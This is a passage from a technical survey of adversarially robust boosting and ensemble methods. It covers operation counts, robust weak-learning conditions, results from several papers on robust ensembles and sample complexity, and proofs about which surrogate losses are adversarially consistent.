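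One can still compute a guarantee for a model after retraining it. Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing model has 200 trees of depth at most 6, so the term-by-term bound requires at most 200 × 64 = 12,800 leaf checks per input. But the retraining does nothing to make that bound tight, so the bound may certify far fewer inputs than survive the attacks.

### Operation counts for 1,000 and 100,000 points

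The next table compares the work needed to find the best threshold on one coordinate at one node. It counts k log₂ k steps for sorting k numbers and one step for each threshold-point pair, and ignores smaller terms. The last row assumes 100 existing stumps and uses the O(n² T log T) upper estimate for exact training.

| Search | Count | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | n log₂ n | 10,000 | 1.7 million |
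| Robust 0-1 loss, or the bound with running totals | 2n log₂ 2n | 22,000 | 3.5 million |
| GROOT | 3n log₂ 3n | 35,000 | 5.5 million |
| Moving points one by one | n² | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Bound-based booster as published | 2n² | 2 million | 20 billion |
| Exact robust loss for stumps | 2n² · T log₂ T | 1.3 billion | 13 trillion |

At a billion steps per second, the published bound-based search takes 2 milliseconds per coordinate for 1,000 points and 20 seconds for 100,000. An MNIST-sized input has 784 coordinates, so adding one stump takes about 1.6 seconds with 1,000 points and 4.4 hours with 100,000. Adding a hundred stumps with 100,000 points would take 18 days, or about five minutes if the program maintained running totals.

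Real running times also depend on the software, the number of trees and their depth. Gerlach and colleagues had 6,400 training points for each of their three largest datasets. At that size, by the table's formulas, the bound-based search needs 300 times as much computation as GROOT's search. The measured running times for Robust Boost were about 140, 450 and 1,100 times those for GROOT.

Even without running totals, the booster could save most of this time by testing fewer thresholds. With 100 thresholds per coordinate, the count for 100,000 points falls from 20 billion to 10 million, but the best threshold may lie between two of those tested.

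## Does combining weak learners still drive the error down?

Cheap rounds are only worth having if each one brings the ensemble closer to zero errors. AdaBoost comes with such a guarantee. With AdaBoost's choice of coefficient, a round in which the new learner has weighted error e multiplies the average exponential loss by 2√(e(1 − e)). The average loss starts at 1 and never falls below the training error, so after T rounds

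training error ≤ 2√(e₁(1 − e₁)) · … · 2√(e_T(1 − e_T)).

In the example with five points on a line, the weighted errors of 0.2, 0.25 and 1/6 give factors of 0.8, 0.866 and 0.745. Their product, 0.52, is the average exponential loss of the three-stump ensemble. A factor is below 1 whenever the weighted error e is below ½, so even learners only slightly better than a coin flip reduce this loss.

### The same product for robust errors

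PRAdaBoost, the robust AdaBoost of Guo and colleagues, counts a weak learner as wrong on every point where some allowed shift makes it wrong, so the weighted error e becomes the total weight of those points. If the learners vote −1 or +1 and have nonnegative coefficients, each round multiplies the exponential loss in the term-by-term bound by 2√(e(1 − e)), the same factor as in ordinary AdaBoost. The product of these factors over all rounds therefore bounds the robust training error.

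The product also bounds the certified error. Once the product drops below 1/n, the term-by-term bound is positive at all n training points, which certifies them all without a solver. The next table shows how fast this happens if the robust weighted error is the same in every round.

| Robust weighted error | Bound after 100 rounds | Bound after 200 rounds | Rounds until the bound is below 1/1,000 |
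|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0.00000003 | 80 |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 339 |
| 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1,375 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 | about 34,500 |

The restriction on the coefficients matters. In ordinary boosting, a learner with an error of 0.7 is as useful as one with an error of 0.3, because a negative coefficient reverses its votes. Reversing them does not help at a point where the adversary can change the vote, because that point counts as an error for both the learner and its reverse. If such points have total weight c, the two robust errors add up to 1 + c. With c = 0.3, both errors could be 0.65, and neither version would be useful.

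### Points near the threshold

A stump that votes differently on its two sides counts as wrong on every point within ε of its threshold, whatever the label. Suppose the values of a coordinate are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all weights are equal and the threshold is at 0.5. Then a share 2ε of the points lies within ε of the threshold, so the robust weighted error is at least 0.4 for ε = 0.2 and at least 0.6 for ε = 0.3, even if the stump makes no mistakes on unshifted points. MNIST is easier because few of its pixel values lie that close to the middle of the range.

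Reweighting adds to the difficulty. After each round, the points counted as the latest learner's errors hold exactly half of the total weight, and many of them may lie close to its threshold. The next stump has to split somewhere else, where few heavily weighted points are within ε.

Success is guaranteed only if, for every possible weighting of the points, at least one learner has a robust error below ½. No set of learners meets this condition if the balls around two points with opposite labels overlap, because every learner has a robust error of at least ½ when each of those two points has weight ½. In the five-point example, the points at 0.3 and 0.5 have opposite labels, and their balls overlap when ε is 0.15.

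### What boosting added to robust trees

Guo and colleagues prove the robust bound for PRAdaBoost in a slightly simpler form. A learner with robust error e has an advantage of γ = ½ − e over a coin flip, and its factor in the bound is √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). The robust training error is therefore at most exp(−2Σγ_t²). If e = 0.4 in every round, this bound is 0.135 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.130 for the product of the exact factors. Andriushchenko and Hein's guarantee for boosted trees does not include such a rate.

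In practice, boosting added little to the accuracy of a single robust tree. Across 18 datasets, one of Guo and colleagues' trees averaged 78.0% accuracy under attack, and PRAdaBoost with up to 100 of them averaged 79.2%. The ensemble did better on 16 of the datasets but gained more than four percentage points on only two. One of these was MNIST 2 versus 6, where accuracy rose from 89.5% to 94.4%. Two plausible reasons for the small gains are that the trees had no depth limit, so a single tree was already a strong classifier, and that PRAdaBoost stops as soon as a tree's robust weighted error exceeds ½.

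PRAdaBoost was significantly better than Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees on nine datasets and worse on two, with no clear difference on seven. Three of the nine wins are on CIFAR-10 image pairs where the older method did not finish within 12 hours. PRAdaBoost was about ten times faster, so its main advantage is speed. The theorem covers only the training set, and Guo and colleagues leave the error on new data to future work.

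### More than two classes

Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) extend the guarantee to K classes in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*. They assign weights to pairs of a training example and a wrong label y′. A learner loses 1 on a pair if some shift makes it output y′, and gains 1 if it outputs the true label y under every shift. Their robust weak-learning condition is that, for every weighting, some learner's weighted average gain exceeds its weighted average loss by at least a fixed γ > 0. With two classes, this means a robust weighted error of at most (1 − γ)/2.

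Under this condition, some weighted vote of the learners is robust on the whole training set. The proof models boosting as a game in which one player chooses the weighting and the other chooses a learner. Under the condition, the second player can win at least γ after seeing the weighting. By the minimax theorem, the second player can do equally well by moving first, as long as random choices are allowed. The probabilities of those choices become the vote weights. For every training example with correct label y and every wrong label y′, the learners that output y under all shifts have more total vote weight than those that output y′ under some shift. So y gets more of the weighted vote than y′ at every shifted input.

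For example, three learners might each fail under attack on a different one of three points. However the points are weighted, the lightest has at most a third of the total weight, so the learner that fails there has a weighted robust error of at most ⅓. An equal vote of all three learners is correct on every point even under attack, because only one learner fails on each point.

Checking the condition requires searching for a harmful shift separately for each of the K − 1 wrong labels. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also use a stricter condition that needs only one search per example, for a shift that produces any wrong label. This condition again requires a robust weighted error below ½, although random guessing among ten classes is right only 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the single large network in their experiments withstood attacks with ε = 8/255 on 46% of test images. The condition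 applies to training images, on which networks usually do better, but it is clearly difficult for a weak learner to meet.

Finding the vote with the fewest robust errors is intractable in general, so Abernethy and colleagues minimise a robust cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy is the logistic loss for several classes. If the ensemble gives class k the score s_k, the loss is

−ln(exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k)),

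and the robust version takes its largest value over the ball. The loss is at least ln 2 whenever a wrong class scores as high as y, so the robust cross-entropy divided by ln 2 bounds the robust error. If the learners are fixed, the scores are linear in the vote weights, so the objective is convex in those weights, just as the robust exponential loss is. It is not convex in the parameters inside the neural networks that serve as learners, and the algorithm has to train those as well.

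### A shortcut for training, and what it cost

Abernethy and colleagues add one network at a time and look for harmful shifts with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that raises the loss while keeping it inside the ball. They store the earlier ensemble's scores at the unshifted image and attack only the new network, so they don't have to run every earlier network at each step of the attack.

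The resulting loss can be too high or too low. Suppose that in a two-class problem, the earlier ensemble has a margin of 2 at the original input and −1 at its worst shift, and the new network has a margin of 0.5 everywhere. The shortcut uses a margin of 2.5, but the true worst-case margin is −0.5, so the loss is too low. The term-by-term bound would store the −1 and correctly give −0.5 here, but the −1 is hard to compute for neural networks.

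The experiments compare five small networks with one large network trained on PGD attacks. All are ResNets, a standard family of image networks, and the number in each name is the layer count. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Dataset and ε | One large network | Five smaller networks | Five slightly deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.4 (ResNet-110) | 93.4 (ResNet-12) | 93.8 (ResNet-18) |
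| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.0 (ResNet-110) | 45.6 (ResNet-20) | 47.4 (ResNet-32) |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 37.0 (ResNet-50) | 33.8 (ResNet-20) | 39.7 (ResNet-32) |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 11.0 (ResNet-50) | 12.2 (ResNet-20) | 14.0 (ResNet-32) |

Only the ensembles with deeper base networks do better, although Abernethy and colleagues write that their ensembles do better in every case. Their conclusion that the base network needs a certain complexity fits the table better.

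They also report that the ensembles took only a fraction of the large networks' training time. On CIFAR-10 the five stages took 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data, 310 in all, so the time savings came from small networks being faster to train. The finished ensembles were larger than the networks they were compared with, slightly on CIFAR-10 and considerably on ImageNet, which may account for part of the gain in accuracy. The comparison also leaves out faster kinds of adversarial training that already existed in 2021.

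### Learners that fail at different shifts

All of these guarantees count a learner as wrong on an example if any single shift defeats it. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is stricter than necessary. Its example has a single training point at 0 with label +1, and ε is 1. Each learner votes +1 everywhere except on an interval of length 0.1 somewhere between −1 and 1. The adversary can defeat any of these learners, so each has a robust weighted error of 1, and the conditions above fail completely. But if three of the learners have intervals that do not overlap, no single shift defeats more than one of them. Their votes then always sum to at least 1, so the combined vote is robust, even though the term-by-term bound on that sum is −3.

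Under Zhang and colleagues' weaker condition, the adversary first chooses probabilities for the shifted inputs, and some learner must then beat a coin flip on them by a fixed amount. With several classes, the learner must output the true label more often than the wrong label paired with it. In the example, the range from −1 to 1 can be divided into 20 intervals of length 0.1. At least one has a probability of no more than 10%, so the learner that errs there is right at least 90% of the time.

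By the minimax theorem, this condition holds exactly when some weighted vote of the learners is robust on every training point. So no boosting method that combines the same learners by voting can succeed under a weaker condition.

MRBoost keeps a weight for every shift of every training point and raises it when a learner misclassifies that shifted point. Each new learner minimises the weighted error, and the final ensemble gives all learners an equal vote. The ensemble's smallest margin over all training points and shifts approaches the largest possible value, with a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√T for d coordinates and T rounds. This convergence is very slow in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, the paper's bound on the gap stays above 1, the largest margin a vote can have, for hundreds of millions of rounds.

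The version for neural networks cannot store a weight for every shift, because a ball contains infinitely many. Instead, it picks one shift per image using a PGD attack on the current ensemble, including the network being trained. It also changes the loss to margin cross-entropy, which adds a second term to ordinary cross-entropy. This term is the cross-entropy of a wrong class after reversing the sign of all the scores, and it pushes that class's score down. With two classes, margin cross-entropy is twice the ordinary cross-entropy.

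Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and five networks. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18 networks, trained together | 82.6 | 51.7 |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.7 | 52.3 |
| Abernethy and colleagues' method, five ResNet-18 networks | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| The same, with each network starting from the previous one | 82.8 | 53.3 |
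| Margin boosting, first network only | 81.3 | 51.9 |
| Margin boosting, all five networks | 86.2 | 54.4 |

Adding four more networks raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 percentage points and clean accuracy by almost five. The ensemble beat single models and joint training, but this real gain is far from the exponential fall in AdaBoost's error bound. The figures also depend on the attack used. Stronger attacks have broken many earlier robust ensembles, and Zhang and colleagues broke one of them.

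### Learners that are robust on one point in ten

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) starts with a learner that may be accurate on ordinary inputs but robust on far fewer than half of them. The learner must be robust on a fraction β of any distribution of inputs whose true labels don't change under allowed shifts, and β can be as low as 10%. In return, to count as robust, a prediction must stay constant within 2ε of the input, which is twice the adversary's radius.

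The doubled radius lets a classifier check whether its own answer is safe. Suppose an adversary moves x to z, at most ε away. The classifier is given only z, so it checks every input within ε of z and abstains unless the prediction is the same at all of them. The original x is one of those inputs, so any answer the classifier gives matches its prediction at x. All of those inputs lie within 2ε of x, so if the prediction is constant within 2ε of x, the classifier never abstains.

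The algorithm, β-RoBoost, builds a cascade instead of a vote. It trains a first classifier, keeps the examples where an adversary could make that classifier abstain, trains a second classifier on examples of that kind, and so on. A new input goes to the first classifier in the sequence that does not abstain. Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the remaining probability uncovered, so to reach a robust error of r the algorithm needs

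T = ln(2/r)/β

rounds. For β = 0.1 and r = 0.1 this is 30 rounds, after which at most 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the inputs remain uncovered. The rest of the allowance goes to ordinary mistakes. Each classifier may misclassify a fraction βr/2 of the unshifted inputs it trains for, which is 0.5% in this case. By adding a layer of ordinary boosting on top, Blum and colleagues relax this to β/6, or 1.7%, for any target r.

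For image classifiers, the limit on ordinary mistakes looks harder to meet. The large CIFAR-10 network in Abernethy and colleagues' comparison withstood attacks at 16/255 on 28.9% of test images, so some robustness is achievable at twice the usual radius of 8/255. But the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained misclassify at least 13% of unshifted images. The cascade also has to check a whole ball around every input, which is easy for a single tree but takes much more computation for a neural network.

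Blum and colleagues prove that the doubled radius is necessary. If a learner is robust within ε on more than half of every distribution, ordinary boosting works. But they construct a problem in which a learner makes no ordinary mistakes and is robust within ε on exactly half of the distribution, and no algorithm can reach a robust error below ½. Conversely, any algorithm that achieves a low robust error at radius ε yields a learner that is robust within 2ε on nearly half of the distribution.

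### How many training examples are enough?

A robust training error of zero does not guarantee a low robust error on new data. The usual guarantees rely on the VC dimension v of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Without an adversary, any classifier in the class that fits the training set has low error on new data once the number of examples n is large compared with v. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that this can fail under attack even when v is 1, and that for some classes every method that outputs a single member of the class fails. Combining many classifiers can still succeed, but their bound on the number of examples their boosting-based method needs is exponential in v, and the method requires on the order of nᵛ training runs.

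Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces the bound to a linear one with a much simpler method. Bagging trains classifiers on random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Here each training run must return the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on its resample. If some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the distribution, the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times

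(v + ln(1/p))/n,

except with probability p. Doubling the training set therefore halves the bound, whatever the shape or size of the perturbation sets.

The proof relies on the same effect as Zhang and colleagues' intervals. At a typical new point, each classifier may be fooled by some shift, but few are fooled by the same one. For any fixed rule that assigns one shift to every input, each classifier is correct on its own training examples after that shift, because it is correct on them under all allowed shifts. Ordinary VC theory therefore limits its average error on new examples shifted by the rule. This holds even for the rule that picks the shift that fools the most classifiers, so at most new points no single shift fools a majority.

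The number of classifiers needed grows with the dual VC dimension v*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers, v* is about equal to the ordinary VC dimension v, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, or 63 when v is 5. Montasser proves that for some classes, any algorithm that makes fewer than v* such training runs has a robust error above 20% with probability at least ⅓, however many examples it receives. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers is enough to reach the optimal rate.

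Bagging can train its learners in parallel, while boosting must train them one at a time because each learner's results determine how the data is reweighted for the next. But boosting can start from learners that do only slightly better than random guessing under attack, whereas bagging, in this theorem, needs learners that already fit their resamples robustly.

When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, Montasser's algorithm first finds the largest part of the training set that some classifier in the class fits robustly, then runs ordinary boosting on that part with the bagged vote as the weak learner. Its robust error exceeds the lowest in the class by an amount that shrinks like √(v/n), up to logarithmic factors.

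Neither result covers forests of greedily trained robust trees, such as GROOT's. These forests also combine the votes of trees trained on resampled data, but greedy training is not guaranteed to find the tree with the fewest robust errors.

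## Does minimising a convex robust loss minimise the robust error?

Most guarantees for combining weak learners matter when the robust loss can fall almost to zero, because the robust error never exceeds the loss and so must fall with it. On many distributions, though, the loss cannot get near zero. If every label is a coin flip, the lowest attainable exponential loss is 1. A bound of 1 rules out no error rate, although predicting the same class everywhere has an error of only ½. A useful guarantee must then show that functions approaching the lowest possible loss also approach the lowest possible robust error, which may not be true when the loss is convex.

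### Consistency without an adversary

The risk of a function F is its expected loss over the whole distribution of the data, and its excess risk is how far this lies above the lowest risk that any function can reach. Let φ be a surrogate loss, such as φ(α) = exp(−α), and consider an input whose label is +1 with probability η. If F outputs α there, the expected loss at that input is the conditional risk

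C(η, α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

C*(η) is the lowest conditional risk over all outputs α. For the exponential loss, the best output is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), and C*(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). When η = 0.8, the best output is 0.693 and the conditional risk is 0.8, as for AdaBoost's first stump in the five-point example. The lowest possible error at this input is 0.2.

A loss is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of functions whose excess surrogate risk goes to zero also has excess error going to zero. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input with a fixed η. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues recall in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that the two properties are equivalent for continuous losses when there is no adversary. In that case, minimising the risk means minimising C at every input separately, because F can take any value at one input regardless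 of its values elsewhere.

Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. To see why this is enough, take η above ½. The slope of C(η, α) at α = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0), which is negative, so the best output has the right, positive sign. Every output at or below zero has a conditional risk of at least φ(0), so its risk exceeds the minimum C*(η) by at least φ(0) − C*(η). For the exponential loss this gap is 0.2 at η = 0.8, 0.02 at η = 0.6 and 0.0002 at η = 0.51. At η = ½ the gap is zero, but both signs then have the same error.

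If a convex loss has a kink at zero, minimising it may not minimise the error. For example, the loss max(0, 1 − α, 1 − 3α) has a slope of −3 just below zero and −1 just above it. At η = 0.6, its conditional risk is lowest at α = 0. The risk of the outputs −1, −½, −⅓ and so on approaches that minimum, but they all predict the wrong class, with an error of 0.6 where 0.4 is possible.

Earlier sections counted a margin of zero as an error for both labels, which is the cautious choice for an upper bound. Meunier and colleagues point out that under this rule no convex loss would be consistent, even without an adversary. If the label is a coin flip, F = 0 minimises every convex loss, but its error under the rule is 1, when ½ is possible. From here on, an output of exactly zero therefore counts as a prediction of −1.

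### A sequence that minimises the loss and fails on every point

With an adversary, inputs with η = ½ are no longer harmless, because although either sign is still fine, it must be the same everywhere in the ball around the input.

Meunier and colleagues found a counterexample with a single input. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) extends it to inputs distributed over a ball. Both classes are equally likely and uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius R, so every input in the ball has η = ½. The perturbation radius is ε = 2R, so the adversary can move any point in the ball to any other.

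Both labels are equally likely at every input, so every function has an error of at least ½ even without an adversary. Predicting −1 everywhere has a robust error of ½, so this is the minimum. Similarly, the minimum robust exponential loss is 1, because no function can go below C*(½) = 1 and F = 0 reaches it.

Let F_n equal 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. If a point has label +1, the adversary puts it anywhere except the centre, so its margin is −1/n. If it has label −1, the adversary moves it to the centre, so its margin is also −1/n. Every point is therefore misclassified and has a loss of exp(1/n). As n grows, the loss tends to its minimum of 1 while the robust error stays at 1. The next table compares F_n with a function that outputs 1/n everywhere.

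| n | Robust loss of F_n | Robust error of F_n | Robust loss of the constant 1/n | Robust error of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 1 | 1.543 | ½ |
| 10 | 1.105 | 1 | 1.005 | ½ |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1 | 1.00005 | ½ |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1 | 1.0000005 | ½ |

The upper bound holds in every row and is almost exact for F_n. Once both losses are close to 1, however, it can't be used to distinguish the two functions.

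The failure appears only in the sequence. F = 0 is the only function that attains the minimum loss on the ball, and its robust error is ½, the best possible. Without an adversary, a surrogate loss is consistent if every minimiser of its risk also minimises the error. Here that condition holds, but the loss is still inconsistent. This matters for boosting, which may never reach a minimiser.

The example needs neither the large radius nor the single exceptional point. A radius of R is enough, because a perturbation only has to move each point with label −1 to the centre. Frank (2025) states the example this way in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. For a smaller ε, F_n can alternate between 1/n and −1/n in stripes narrower than ε, so that it takes both signs within ε of every point. On a line, two stumps are enough to replace the centre with a short interval. One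 jumps from −1/n to 1/n at the left end of the interval, and the other drops from 0 to −2/n at the right end.

### Which losses pass the test

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the coin flip is the only obstacle. A loss φ is adversarially consistent exactly when

the infimum over α of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 is strictly less than φ(0).

The left-hand side is C*(½), the lowest conditional risk when both labels are equally likely, and φ(0) is the conditional risk of outputting zero there. So the condition requires some nonzero output to have strictly lower conditional risk than zero. If the two sides are equal, the robust loss of the sequence F_n, φ(−1/n), tends to the minimum φ(0), and the counterexample works as before.

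The theorem assumes that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing in the margin, and that it tends to zero as the margin grows. This covers the exponential, hinge and logistic losses but not squared error. The theorem applies to two classes and to ε-balls in any norm, and it minimises over all Borel measurable functions, which include every classifier one could write down. Smaller function classes need a separate analysis. For linear classifiers and neural networks, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) also reports negative results for convex losses.

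| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | Lowest average of φ(α) and φ(−α) | Where the lowest average occurs | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−α) | 1 | 1 | α = 0 | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 | α from −1 to 1 | No |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | α = 0 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(α)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Every α | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | In the limit, as α goes to ±∞ | Yes |
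| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | α ≥ ρ or α ≤ −ρ | Yes |

For the exponential loss, the average is (exp(α) + exp(−α))/2, which has its minimum of 1 at α = 0. For the hinge loss, the average is 1 for α between −1 and 1, because the rise in one label's loss offsets the fall in the other's, and it grows outside that range. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for every margin at or below zero, so a worse mistake does not increase it. At α = ρ, one label has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, which average to ½.

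No convex loss can satisfy the condition. Zero is the midpoint between α and −α, and a convex function at a midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends:

φ(0) ≤ (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 for every α.

When both labels are equally likely, the outputs 1 and −1 are equally good, but at their average, 0, an arbitrarily small change in the output reverses the prediction. A convex loss cannot be higher at 0 than at both 1 and −1. Convexity also guarantees that the convex problems in robust boosting have no false minima, so dropping it to gain consistency means losing that guarantee.

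The plain sigmoid is non-convex but still fails the condition, because the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is ½ at every output t, including zero. Shifting the curve right by any τ > 0 raises φ(0) above ½ without changing the limits, so the shifted sigmoid meets the condition.

Meunier and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially calibrated. Consistency requires calibration, because it must hold for every distribution, including those with a single input, so no convex loss is consistent either. They also showed that shifted losses of the sigmoid type are calibrated, and conjectured that these losses are consistent. Proving the conjecture took another step because calibration considers one ball at a time, but balls around different inputs can overlap, as two do in the five-point example at ε = 0.15. When they overlap, the robust risk cannot be minimised separately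 at each input.

### The adversary as a shift of two distributions

Frank and Niles-Weed get around the overlap with a minimax theorem, which lets the adversary move before the learner. Let P₁ be the distribution of the points with label +1 and P₀ that of the points with label −1, each scaled by the probability of its class. The adversary moves each part of P₁ and P₀ by at most ε, producing two new distributions, P₁′ and P₀′, each within ε of the original in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The learner sees P₁′ and P₀′ and then chooses F.

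For the learner this is an ordinary problem without an adversary. If η′ is the probability of label +1 at a given place after the move, the lowest conditional risk there is C*(η′), and the lowest total risk is the average of C*(η′) over the moved data. The adversary therefore tries to pile opposite labels on top of each other, because C* is largest at ½. Moving second cannot hurt the learner, so the result is at most the lowest robust risk. The theorem establishes that the two are equal:

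lowest robust risk = largest average of C*(η′), over all moves of at most ε.

Pydi and Jog proved this for the 0-1 loss in 2021, for distributions that have densities. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) extended the result to surrogate losses and to all distributions. They also proved that the maximum exists, so there is always an optimal attack.

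With only two of the five points, 0.3 with label +1 and 0.5 with label −1, each having probability ½, the adversary cannot move them to the same place at ε = 0.05. So η′ is 0 or 1 everywhere, and the lowest robust risk is 0. At ε = 0.15 the adversary can move both to 0.4, where η′ = ½. The lowest robust exponential loss is then 1, and the lowest robust error is ½.

Each point here has a fixed label, but the adversary can create a tie by moving two oppositely labelled points to the same place, and this is enough for the exponential loss to fail. A stump that outputs −1/n below 0.4 and 1/n from 0.4 on misclassifies both points even before they move. Yet its worst margin on each point is only −1/n, so its robust exponential loss is exp(1/n), which tends to the minimum of 1 as n grows. Its ρ-margin loss, by contrast, is 1 for every n, twice the minimum of ½. Whether convex losses still work depends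 on whether the distribution lets the adversary create such ties.

An optimal attack in this sense does not depend on the classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that it is a worst-case attack on every function that attains the lowest robust risk, and that some attack is optimal for all the losses they consider. They suggest that this could explain transfer attacks, in which inputs altered to fool one neural network also fool another. The explanation is tentative, because the theorem concerns exact minimisers over all functions, while trained networks and ensembles are approximate minimisers over restricted classes. In 2022 they left open how to compute these attacks. They also suggest that training should adjust the classifier and the attack together, whereas adversarial training looks for a new attack on each version of the classifier.

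Frank later restated the related fact that every optimal attack for the surrogate loss is also optimal for the robust error. So the exponential loss fails because outputs can shrink towards zero while barely increasing the loss, not because it prepares the classifier for the wrong attack.

### Why a strict inequality is enough

To prove consistency, fix an optimal attack and let F_n be any sequence that drives the robust surrogate risk to its minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed show that two things then happen in the limit, a form of what optimisation theory calls complementary slackness:

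- F_n minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the data after the optimal attack.
- The optimal attack does as much damage to F_n, measured by the surrogate loss, as the best attack tailored to F_n.

They also show that any sequence with the same two properties for the 0-1 loss minimises the robust error. The proof therefore has to show that a sequence with both properties for φ also has them for the 0-1 loss.

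The first property carries over because the strict inequality also makes φ consistent without an adversary. Meunier and colleagues had already shown this for their shifted losses. Convex losses fail on the second property, which is harder. With the wrong-way stump, moving both points to 0.4 gives both an output of 1/n, so the average loss is (exp(1/n) + exp(−1/n))/2. A tailored attack raises it to exp(1/n). The difference is about 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows. But the first attack causes an error of ½ and the second an error of 1 for every n, because the 0-1 loss jumps at zero.

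The strict inequality keeps outputs away from the jump. For example, under the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, the conditional risk of an output α between −1 and 1 is 1 − ηα when α is positive and 1 − (1 − η)|α| when α is negative. The risk is lowest at 1 or −1, and any output between −½ and ½ has a conditional risk at least ¼ above the minimum, whatever η is. Since F_n has almost no excess risk on the attacked data, the share of that data with an output in this range must tend to zero.

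Suppose a point with label +1 is still classified correctly after the optimal attack, although a different shift would fool F_n. Except for a vanishing share of outputs near zero, the output after the optimal attack is above ½, so the loss is below ½. At the other shift, the output is zero or negative and the loss is 1. The optimal attack therefore gives a loss more than ½ below what is possible at this point. By the second property, the total shortfall tends to zero, so the share of such points does too. The same argument covers label −1. In the limit, the robust error of F_n therefore equals its error under the optimal attack, which is at its minimum by the first property. By the minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss, that minimum is no higher than the lowest robust error, which completes the proof.

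For other losses that satisfy the condition, only the numbers change. Frank and Niles-Weed split the conditional risk into two parts:

C(η, α) = (η − ½)·(φ(α) − φ(−α)) + ½·(φ(α) + φ(−α)).

Let a be the smallest positive output that minimises the second part (a can be infinite, as it is for the shifted sigmoid). If η is at least ½, the first part never increases with α, and the second is lower at a than anywhere between −a and a. The best output is therefore never strictly between −a and a. For η below ½, the same argument applies with the signs reversed. For a convex loss, zero always minimises the second part, so there is no such gap around zero.

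The ρ-margin loss also has a much shorter proof. Its lowest conditional risk is min(η, 1 − η), exactly the lowest possible error, so by the minimax theorem its lowest robust risk equals the lowest robust error. Since the loss is never below the 0-1 loss, subtracting this common minimum from both sides gives

excess robust error ≤ excess robust ρ-margin risk.

Here the upper bound implies consistency because it has the same minimum as the error. With the exponential loss, the minimums differ when both labels are equally likely (η = ½). The lowest loss is then 1 and the lowest error is ½, and the failing sequences have an error between these two values. Halving the exponential loss would make the minimums equal at η = ½, but the loss would then be only ½ at a margin of zero and would no longer be an upper bound on the error.

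## On which data does a convex loss still succeed, and how fast?

The exponential loss fails when an optimal attack creates places where both labels are equally likely, but on many distributions the adversary cannot do this. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial consistency and the uniqueness of the adversarial bayes classifier*, worked out which distributions are safe, provided the data have a density, meaning that no set of zero volume, such as a single point, has positive probability.

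The answer depends on the adversarial Bayes classifiers, the classifiers with the lowest possible robust error. There are usually several. Frank proves that, for data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent exactly when these classifiers differ only in harmless ways. She calls this condition uniqueness up to degeneracy.

### Harmless and harmful differences

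Describe a classifier by the set of inputs it labels +1, and let A₁ and A₂ be two adversarial Bayes classifiers. They are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set A with

A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ A ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, one can relabel the inputs on which they disagree in any way without raising the robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two of them are equivalent in this sense.

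For example, suppose half the data have label −1 and are spread evenly between −0.3 and −0.1, and the other half have label +1 and are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3. With ε = 0.05, the adversary cannot move any point into the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A threshold anywhere in that interval gives a robust error of zero, and so does any other labelling of the interval. The condition holds, and the exponential loss is consistent.

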